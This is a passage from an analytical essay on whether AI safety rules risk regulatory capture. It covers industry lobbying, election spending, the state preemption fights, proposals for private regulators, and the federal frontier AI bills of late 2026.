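Their definition of capture is also very broad. Two of the most common mechanisms were disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, for example on copyright and privacy. A company that breaks copyright law may deserve punishment, but it hasn't bent the law in its favour unless officials change the law or decline to enforce it. Hyping a product also counts as a mechanism. Birhane and colleagues say they can't tell from their results whether any of this affected regulation, but they still urge policymakers to treat corporate capture as an emergency.

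The articles described ten people who had moved between government and industry in ways that created a conflict: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four cases, an official owned part of a company while in office. That doesn't prove anyone made a corrupt decision, but outsiders can check what those officials decided and who gained.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

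Accelerationists think AI companies talk about safety to get rules passed, but *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety work to avoid rules. The paper analyses companies' public statements and policy submissions without sampling them systematically, so it can show that the tactic exists but not how common it is.

The paper describes two tactics. A company can design its technology so that an existing law arguably doesn't apply, for example by training on synthetic data and claiming that privacy law covers only data about real people. It can also use technical work to influence future laws. The paper's main example of this second tactic is safety evaluations, the tests developers run to find dangerous capabilities.

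Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI promise in voluntary policies to strengthen safeguards if a test shows a model has become dangerous. These promises are useful only if the tests are fairly reliable. But when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies describe the science of testing as immature. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think the two claims support each other, because the tests justify letting companies regulate themselves, and the need for better tests justifies more research instead of law.

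Both claims can be true, because a rough test may be good enough to make a careful company slow down but too rough for a court to punish anyone over. Yew and Judge don't deny that safety techniques may work. Their argument is strongest where the immaturity of the science becomes a reason to delay rules indefinitely, since the companies hold much of the information that would help the science mature.

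All of this would be weakening capture, and nearly all of it is evidence only of attempts. Officials did later grant one request. Google asked the EU to make clear that open-source software fell outside the AI Act, and the final law exempts free and open-source systems unless they fall under its rules for high-risk systems, banned practices or transparency. Yew and Judge don't show that Google's request caused the exemption, which open-source groups also wanted. If it did, a large company used its influence to lower a barrier for small developers.

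### What companies tell regulators

AI companies might use their expertise to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match, which scholars call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea by collecting public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten American federal agencies. After removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its output against a hand-labelled sample.

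Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses didn't cite themselves unusually often. Of all self-citations, 55 per cent came from 38 commenters, and only ten of them were businesses.

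Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That conclusion is fair, but citations are an imperfect measure of what a company knows. A developer may cite nothing and still give officials information that nobody else has by describing its own unpublished tests. Counting trade associations separately from businesses also makes industry look less prepared than it is. These associations often speak for companies and cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so a company can leave the legal argument to its association.

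The researchers did not record whether a comment asked for stricter or looser rules, so their results can't distinguish weakening capture from entrenching capture. They also couldn't measure influence, because many of the proposals have not led to a regulation. Even an official's reply to a comment would be weak evidence of influence. In a study of 854 federal rules that the researchers cite, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

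### Lobbying budgets

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The table gives figures for the first half of 2026 from Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, republished the first-quarter figures.

| | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
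| Meta | $7.1 million | nearly $6 million |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz's quarterly lobbying spending reportedly passed $1 million for the first time in the third quarter of 2025, which put the investment firm in the same range as the leading AI labs.

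The labs' budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. (POGO, an American watchdog group, evidently counts more than Issue One does. Its figures imply about $6.1 million for the same three companies in the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million.)

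Six AI companies, including Meta, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress, Fortune (2026) reported. Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million from all clients for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

Stigler would have expected this spending, but the totals show only that companies are trying to influence policy, not what they wanted. Meta's budget covers privacy, taxes and content moderation as well as AI. Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, cybersecurity and export controls, but disclosure forms don't require a company to say whether it wanted a given standard to be stricter. Some of Anthropic's money supports regulation, even if its draft bill was weaker than the alternative in Congress. An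 advocate of regulation therefore oversimplified in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### Spending on elections

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support like-minded candidates and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". Wei and colleagues interviewed an expert who said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

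The firm followed through on a much larger scale in August 2025, when it helped launch Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major backer, though he gave his own money, not the company's. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Tech Oversight puts the technology industry's total contributions to super PACs for the 2026 midterms at more than $190 million.

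The two camps backed opposite sides that June in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target. Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly spent $27 million on the race, but neither side's preferred candidate won. The reported spending was more than eight times what the two companies spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter.

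Stigler expected a few rich firms to organise easily, but here the leading firms, or people close to them, paid for rival campaigns, and voters chose someone else. This fits poorly with any theory in which the leading labs act together to get the rules they want.

Campaign money can still influence legislators when the side it backs loses. A legislator elsewhere who sees millions of dollars go into one primary may decide not to sponsor an AI bill at all. Tech Oversight quotes a report that accuses the industry of preparing to "discipline candidates who might restrain their power". If that works, the result will be bills that nobody introduces, which makes the danger serious and very hard to measure. The threat is mostly useful for capture that weakens regulation, because frightening legislators away from AI bills can prevent a rule but can't create a barrier to entry.

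### The campaign against state laws

The industry's most ambitious campaign has been for federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to adopt the ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly opposed the ban as too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

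Supporters tried again that autumn. A group affiliated with Leading the Future began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would replace state rules, and Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December they left preemption out of the bill for lack of support. President Trump then signed an executive order, which David Sacks had championed, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

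A president can't repeal a state's law by executive order, though Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state AI regulation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both remain law, and Congress has still not passed a general override of state AI laws.

If the campaign had succeeded, it would have been much closer to capture that weakens rules than to capture that entrenches incumbents. The ten-year ban would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which would have helped every developer, including startups. Its supporters had a reasonable argument that a small company can't easily follow 50 different sets of rules. A single national standard could serve the public well, but a decade without either state or federal rules is much harder to defend on those grounds.

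Wealthy companies and investors wanted preemption, but they have so far lost in Congress. The 99–1 vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that concentrated interests nearly always beat a scattered public. State officials, child-safety groups and musicians worried about imitations of their voices had all objected, so the public side was better organised than Stigler's theory assumes. The executive order is better evidence of influence, because it gave the preemption campaign, which is on the accelerationists' own side, part of what Congress had refused.

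### Do technology companies ask for barriers?

Dean Ball observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that large technology firms have usually exploited existing rules instead of lobbying for new barriers. His observation carries some weight because he opposes a central AI regulator and himself fears regulatory capture.

Most of the record shows technology companies opposing AI rules or trying to weaken them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that much of the industry fought SB 1047 even though its duties applied only to a narrow class of advanced models. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for a lighter AI Act in Europe. The campaign for federal preemption sought to remove rules in every state at once.

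Sam Altman's request for licensing in 2023 is the clearest exception, but it was brief, since OpenAI later campaigned against mandatory approval.

Competition from abroad is a better reason to doubt Ball's observation. Export controls on advanced chips make it harder for Chinese developers to train models that compete with American ones, and Axios lists export controls among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on. The security case for the controls is serious, and Anthropic may support them for that reason alone. Still, they raise rivals' costs in the way the theory of capture describes. They also fit Ball's point about existing rules, since the government already had the power to restrict exports and companies only needed to influence how it used that power.

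Outsiders have twice obtained documents showing what a leading lab requested in private: OpenAI's 2022 paper to European officials and the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026. In both, the company sought lighter duties than those in the main proposal under discussion. Two documents are a small sample, but if companies were asking for barriers only in private, some trace of it should appear in them.

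### Does the evidence prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires a checkable account of the public interest, a policy shift away from that interest, and deliberate industry action that plausibly caused the shift.

The evidence is strongest for the last of these, at least for capture that weakens rules. Companies have asked for softer rules in writing and spent millions of dollars pursuing them. Their requests plausibly made a difference in some cases. Later changes to the AI Act and SB 1047 largely matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for, although other people had pushed in the same direction.

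Regulatory capture requires policy to shift towards industry and away from the public interest, and the evidence shows only the first. The texts of the AI Act, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act all moved towards what the industry wanted. Whether they also moved away from the public interest depends on what the public interest was, and the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues did not agree on that. They named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts also named innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty, and a weaker rule could serve any of those. No study has defined the public interest and then shown that lobbying made a particular AI law fall short of it.

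The best-documented influence on AI law softened the rules, which does not support the accelerationists' objection. If they are right that the risks are too small to justify the rules, then softening them was good for the public and was not capture. If the risks are large, the softening may well have been capture, but of a kind that calls for firmer rules.

The case for entrenching capture fails the test much earlier. Altman's testimony and Anthropic's complaints about Chinese models show that companies have sometimes favoured restrictions on competitors. But no American AI safety law has yet included a barrier that a leading lab asked for, so there is no shift in policy to explain. The objection may still prove right about future laws.

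### What nobody has measured

The most important missing evidence is the effect of AI safety laws on entry. SB 53 is too new, and covers too few companies, for economists to study it as they studied GDPR. Suppose that, without the law, an average of two new developers a year would train a model above its compute threshold, and that new developers appear at random and independently. If only one appeared in the law's first year, that might look like a drop of half. But with an average of two, the chance of seeing one or none is

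e⁻² × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.41.

Even if the law had no effect, a year that bad would happen about 41 per cent of the time, and a year with no new developers 14 per cent of the time. Researchers would need many years of data to detect an effect, and training costs and the supply of investment would change a lot in the meantime.

There is no good comparison group either. A developer in Texas that wants customers in California has to follow California's law, so comparing states won't isolate the effect. Researchers could learn more by checking whether unusually many companies stay just below the $500 million revenue line or sell themselves before crossing it. They could also ask investors whether a safety law had led them to turn down a startup, and track whether American developers publish fewer of their best models. If developers reported what they spend on complying with SB 53, those figures could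 replace the invented $2 million in calculations like the ones above.

Researchers also need a record of failed requests. Studies of capture tend to begin with cases where a company seems to have got its way, which makes influence look more reliable than it is. A better study would list every change each company requested to a bill, note whether it would have softened the rule or kept competitors out, and record whether legislators accepted it. SB 1047 would be a good place to start, because Anthropic's requests are public and Wiener refused several of them. Nobody could compile such a list for most federal bills, because companies must disclose the subjects they lobbied on but not the wording they requested.

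## Does the objection count against all safety rules or only some designs?

Until researchers can measure how AI safety laws affect new developers, the best guide to whether a rule will protect incumbents is its design. Four questions cover most of what matters:

1. How much of the cost is fixed? Fixed costs weigh most on small companies.
2. How much discretion do officials hold? The more they decide by judgement, the more a developer gains from good connections and a familiar name.
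3. Who supplies the evaluators? Whoever chooses and pays them can influence what they find.
4. Does the rule cover small and open-weight developers? A threshold can spare startups, but a duty to control every copy of a model rules out open release.

### Six kinds of rule

| | Fixed cost | Officials' discretion | Who supplies the evaluators | Small and open-weight developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
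| Licensing | High, including delay | High, unless the law sets firm criteria | The government, or firms it approves | A threshold can spare small ones; the most capable open models need approval |
| Disclosure duties | Low | Low | Nobody | A threshold can spare small ones; open developers can comply |
| Mandatory audits | Medium | Low to medium | Usually firms that the developer pays | As for disclosure, if the audit comes before release |
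| Liability | Low | Almost none, since courts decide | Expert witnesses, after the harm | Applies to all; open developers may have most to fear |
| Limits on pace | Low | High | Not settled | Depends on whether the limit binds companies behind the leaders |
| Preemption | Reduces it | Moves power from states to Washington | Depends on the federal law | Both save money |

The capture objection to licensing is much stronger if developers must wait for approval, because an official can then keep a newcomer out just by ignoring the application. If the licence instead takes effect after 30 days unless the official shows in writing that the model poses a danger named in the law, ignoring the application lets the newcomer in.

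Disclosure duties are the hardest safety rules to turn into a barrier to entry, because a small team can write a safety plan and no official has to approve it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that frontier developers should publish such plans. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, told the Lawfare podcast that transparency about these plans was "just a good idea in general for the industry". Disclosure duties are more likely to fail because companies publish vague plans and nobody can make them do better.

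How well an audit works depends on who hires the auditor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers may weaken the rule by picking lenient auditors, and the rule can also keep rivals out if auditors are scarce. If only three firms can examine a frontier model and the leading labs have booked all three for the year, a newcomer may wait months for a report it needs before release.

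Liability imposes little fixed cost on a careful company, and no official can use it to favour an applicant. But a startup may need insurance against a large judgment, and if its insurer demands the same audits a regulator would have, the startup still bears part of the fixed cost of regulation.

An agreed limit on the pace of development needs someone to measure progress and decide when a company has gone too fast, and both jobs leave a lot of room for judgement. If the companies negotiate the limit among themselves, the startups that a bad limit would hurt most will be absent, some because they don't exist yet.

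Companies often ask for federal preemption of state laws, which is not itself a safety rule, in exchange for accepting one. Preemption can help small developers. If a startup pays $200,000 in legal fees to understand each state's law, operating in 20 states costs it $4 million, and a single federal law that cost the same to understand as one state's would save it $3.8 million. Whether the public gains depends on what the federal law contains. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told reporters that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. Preemption also makes it easier for a company to use its influence to weaken the rules, since it has to win only once, in Washington, instead of in every state capital.

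### Could private regulators resist capture?

Two proposals try to take technical decisions away from officials without handing them to the AI companies. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislatures are bad at turning goals into technical requirements, so governments leave the details to industry standards bodies. But those details often involve choices about values, such as how much risk to accept for how much progress, and voters can't hold a standards body to account.

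Under their plan, the government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at a bank. It would license private regulators that could show they achieve that result, and audit them afterwards. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete, which should push them to develop better tools, such as software that samples a bank's transactions automatically.

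This could reduce entrenching capture. A startup with an unusual design could look for a regulator that understands it, instead of having to copy whatever the leading labs do. No single office would decide who may compete. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer of these regulators and might prefer gentle ones. But he and Hadfield first published the idea in December 2019, before Anthropic existed, so he can't have designed it for that company. (He worked at OpenAI then, so he was hardly an outsider.)

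The weak point of Hadfield and Clark's plan is that regulators would compete for the business of the companies they regulate. The plan relies on the government to remove a lax regulator's licence, which works if the government can measure results. Catastrophes, unlike fraud, are too rare to measure this way. Suppose a lax regulator lets each lab run a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe every year, while a strict one keeps the chance to 1 in 10,000. If each oversees five labs for three years, the lax regulator still has a 98.5 per cent chance of a clean record. The government couldn't tell the two apart by their results, but the labs would quickly learn which was cheaper. A regulator with five clients would also lose a fifth of them if it offended one.

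In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball proposes a voluntary scheme. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would receive protection from tort liability (lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse their models. A developer that disliked every certifier could stay out and remain subject to ordinary liability law, so certification couldn't legally bar anyone from the market.

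Ball's scheme could still favour large companies, because protection from lawsuits is worth more to them. Suppose certification costs $2 million a year, and misuse lawsuits would cost a large company $50 million a year on average and a startup $100,000. The large company gains $48 million by joining. The startup would lose $1.9 million, so it stays out, and cautious customers may then prefer its certified rival. The large company's gain comes at the expense of misuse victims, who can no longer sue it. Developers and certifiers would both benefit from an easy standard, and those victims have no say in setting it. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards, but they would have to work against the interests of everyone who pays for certification.

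Open-weight developers might also find it hard to qualify, since a certifier may want them to monitor use or guarantee that safeguards stay in place. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but he expected that this could change and left the decision to a later regime. That decision would be worth a lot of money to companies that sell closed models, so they would have a strong reason to influence the certifiers who made it.

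Private evaluators have since become part of federal bills. In June, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) called them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, endorsed the FRONTIER Act in July, and its chief executive praised "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of funding government tests because good tests don't exist yet and someone has to invent them quickly. That is a stronger reason to pay for research than to let developers choose their own evaluators, because without good tests outsiders can't tell which evaluators are lenient.

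### The federal bills of December 2026

In early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it. Hashim and colleagues point out that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ a lot on discretion and evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act distinguishes most carefully between developers of different sizes. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version sorted developers into three tiers, and each tier also carried the duties of the tiers below it.

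| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed private evaluator for continuous assessment |

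A lab that had spent $2 billion but earned only $20 million would have had only the lightest duties. An open-weight developer could meet all the duties in the lowest tier. The highest costs would have fallen on companies that could easily pay them.

The July version also limited what officials could do. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe in any other way. That clause would have made it harder to repeat the informal licensing of June 2026, though officials could have tried to avoid it by citing different grounds.

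The bill's weak point was the evaluators. They would have had to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a question on which honest experts could easily disagree. A very large developer would have a lot to gain from retaining a more optimistic evaluator. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would have reported every year on whether evaluators were staying independent of the industry. Those reports might have exposed a problem but wouldn't have fixed it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It also sets no binding federal safety standards, which leaves even more to the evaluators' judgment.

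Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act should worry accelerationists most, because it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would be a serious barrier compared with a market where anyone can release anything, but clear criteria and deadlines could make it an improvement on private phone calls from officials. Schiff won't reassure sceptics by writing, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that he was "glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation". He also wanted to require independent monitors inside every AI company. That would be an enormous fixed cost for a startup with a dozen employees, so an exemption would matter a great deal.

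The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Developers therefore couldn't choose a lenient tester. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

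The draft also gives officials by far the most discretion. They could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them. They could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. An official with those powers could hold back one lab while letting another continue. The Commerce Department's testing centre would need strong protection from the White House before anyone should be comfortable with that much discretion. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months, which gives companies plenty of time to lobby over the standards.

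The FRONTIER Act is more exposed to pressure from AI companies, through the evaluators they hire, and the SAFE AI Act to pressure from politicians. The MONITOR Act could face both, since it combines official approval with private evaluators.

### Ball's case against any model regulator

Careful drafting may not be enough if the rules change after they pass. Ball makes the best version of this argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter written during the fight over SB 1047. He assumes that the professions AI threatens, such as law and teaching, can put pressure on regulators, and he imagines what would happen to a small agency whose only task is to prevent AI catastrophes:

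1. No catastrophe occurs, and the staff have little to do except file companies' safety paperwork. They want to show that the agency is useful.
2. Parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, and state schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions ask legislators to act.
3. The legislators turn to the agency, because it employs the government's experts on the same models.
4. The agency has no power over schooling, but it can reread the developer's safety certificate and decide that the assurances in it were inadequate. It demands documents, or the state sues.
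5. The legislature rewards the agency with more staff and wider powers.

The capture Ball describes can happen even if nobody is corrupt and the original law is sensible. It differs from the kind Andreessen described because groups outside the AI industry capture the agency, and the leading AI companies are the victims. Ball's concern therefore applies even to a rule that every AI company opposed.

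Thresholds add to the problem because they become outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, they cover smaller companies, and as training gets more efficient, dangerous models can fall below them. Ball put the improvement in efficiency at about 400 per cent a year, and estimated that, with cheaper computing, a given capability would cost roughly a tenth as much after 12 months. He also noted that many thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but owed much of their ability to later training. A regulator who sees this has a legitimate reason to lower the threshold and cover more companies.

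Readers of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, raised good objections. One feared that without a modest rule in place, legislators would panic after the first scandal and pass a much broader law. Another pointed out that AI companies also have lobbyists, who could just as well ensure that the agency did nothing. Ball agreed that this kind of capture seemed "quite likely" under the version of SB 1047 then before the legislature, because the agency would have paid its staff with fees from AI companies. A third reader said he already expected capture and thought it worth accepting for protection against catastrophe.

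Later events are also a problem for the argument. Ball wanted to avoid a permanent agency and leave narrow interventions to law enforcement, but in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to hold back frontier models without any new safety statute. Powerful groups don't need a frontier model regulator to stop a use of AI, because they can go to school boards, medical boards and courts. A new agency would give them another route, perhaps an easier one, so Ball is right to count that danger against creating one. It doesn't follow that the danger always outweighs the benefit.

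The objection applies mostly to rules that create an office with wide powers and little to do. It is much weaker against a liability law that courts enforce or a duty to publish a safety plan. A legislature could later make either of these stricter, but it could also pass a stricter law if neither existed.

### Four safeguards

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. The June draft of the bill that became the FRONTIER Act put a three-year sunset clause on its preemption of state laws on model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The airline case shows that an expiry date can work. The 1978 deregulation law set a date for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board, and the board closed on schedule at the start of 1985, but Congress had already turned against it by then.

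Occupational licensing is a less encouraging example. Many American states introduced sunset reviews in the 1970s and 1980s, yet Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases of a state ending a licence in about 40 years. The people who benefit from a rule defend it at every review. A sunset clause can also let a company get rid of a good law it dislikes by blocking its renewal. Letting special powers expire, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do, is therefore safer than putting an expiry date on every safety duty.

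Indexed thresholds move automatically as conditions change. Under American merger law, the size of deal that companies must report rises or falls each year with the size of the economy. The Dodd-Frank Act instead fixed its main threshold for stricter bank supervision at $50 billion in assets, and Congress took until 2018 to raise it to $250 billion. Merger law shows that indexing is practical, but the size of the economy is a poor guide to AI. A better index might cover any developer that spends at least a tenth as much as the biggest spender. The threshold would be $1 billion if the biggest spender spent $10 billion a year, and $5 billion if it spent $50 billion. The rule would never come to cover small companies, but it would miss a dangerous model that was cheap to build.

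The July FRONTIER Act took a simpler approach, letting an official raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. That answers Ball's complaint about an early version of SB 1047, which would have let the regulator lower the computing threshold for fine-tuned models at will.

The best evidence is for changing who pays evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. Under that system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some readings. Those auditors reported far more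 truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution.

This is close to the arrangement critics want for AI, except that someone can remeasure a chimney's emissions, while there is no agreed way to recheck a claim that a model won't try to escape human control. Paying evaluators from a pool would remove a reason for them to be lenient, but it wouldn't improve their tests.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with roughly five frontier labs, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with releases. It also need not cost much. LawAI reports that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre. That is ten times the centre's current budget, but a levy of $20 million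 on each of five labs would cover it. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests funding the centre's technical work while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. Capturing the testers would then not be enough to control decisions, though officials without expertise might defer to the testers anyway.

The evidence for limiting staff moves between labs and regulators is more mixed. Personal connections are clearly worth money. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. But the hope of a private job doesn't always make officials lenient. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that the later careers of lawyers at the SEC, America's financial markets regulator,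 mostly fitted the opposite pattern, in which lawyers demonstrate their skill through tough enforcement.

A long ban would also make hiring harder in a field where most experts work for a few companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes special hiring powers and competitive pay so that a public testing centre can attract these experts. A reasonable compromise is to pay evaluators well, make them sell their shares in AI companies, and bar them for a year or two from working for any lab they assessed.

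### Why antitrust critics want stronger regulators

Most of these safeguards would give public regulators more money, expertise and independence. Critics of concentrated corporate power also want stronger public regulators, and they share the accelerationists' premise that large companies will bend the rules if they can. Three such critics, Demand Progress Action, Public Citizen and Economic Security Project Action, signed a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories argued that the government, "not AI companies", must set binding safety standards, because technology companies can't be trusted to write their own. They also called for compulsory independent audits and asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

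In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that a few companies already dominate important parts of the AI business, such as chips and cloud computing. They want the government to use the tools it has long applied to railways and utilities, including equal-access rules, and to provide public alternatives to private services.

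The two camps disagree about where market power comes from. Andreessen thinks competition will discipline AI companies if the state leaves them alone, so a regulator can only make things worse. The antitrust critics think the high cost of chips, data and computing already makes the companies powerful, and that removing the regulator would leave them free to use that power. The critics' view is supported by the cost of a frontier training run, which keeps out far more startups than any current safety law does, while Andreessen's is supported by the falling prices of capable open-weight models.

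A stronger regulator is also more valuable to capture, as the Civil Aeronautics Board was for the airlines. That board could refuse a newcomer for commercial reasons. An agency that could test models, fine companies and force them to open their services to rivals would be much less useful to an incumbent if it couldn't refuse newcomers on those grounds.

### How the verdict depends on the risk

The value of a safety rule is the harm it prevents, minus what it costs in compliance and lost competition. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in a given year without the rule, D the damage it would do, and r the share of that chance which the rule removes. If K is the yearly cost of compliance and L the yearly loss from weaker competition, the rule's yearly value V is

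V = prD − K − L.

Capture that entrenches favoured companies raises L, and may lower r if officials spend their time protecting those companies. Capture that weakens the rules lowers r but usually lowers the costs too. The table uses invented figures for a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage.

| Version of the rule | Share of risk removed | Yearly cost (K + L) | Value if p is 0.1% | Value if p is 1% | Value if p is 5% |
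| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As drafted | 20% | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion | +$1 billion | +$9 billion |
| After entrenching capture | 10% | $3 billion | −$2.9 billion | −$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| After weakening capture | 4% | $0.1 billion | −$0.06 billion | +$0.3 billion | +$1.9 billion |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent a year should oppose all three versions of the rule, and someone who puts it at 5 per cent should prefer any of them to no rule. Entrenching capture turns a worthwhile rule into a harmful one only if the risk is between 0.5 and 3 per cent. At 5 per cent, each of the two kinds of capture wastes roughly $7 billion a year of the rule's value.

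People's estimates of the risk differ by much more than these columns do. Ng's hypothetical one-in-10-million chance of extinction over a century comes to about one in a billion per year. At $10 million per life, somewhat less than American agencies use, the loss from 8 billion deaths would be $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. A rule that removed 20 per cent of Ng's risk would then be worth $16 million a year, far less than the $1 billion it costs. If all three of his assumptions are ten times too low, the same rule is worth $16 billion a year.

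The loss of competition can be just as decisive. Suppose the rule also drove open-weight models off the market, allowing AI companies with $200 billion in combined sales to raise prices by 10 per cent. Customers would pay about $20 billion more a year. If the rule still removed 20 per cent of the risk, the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe would have to exceed 10 per cent, instead of 0.5 per cent, for customers and the public to benefit overall.
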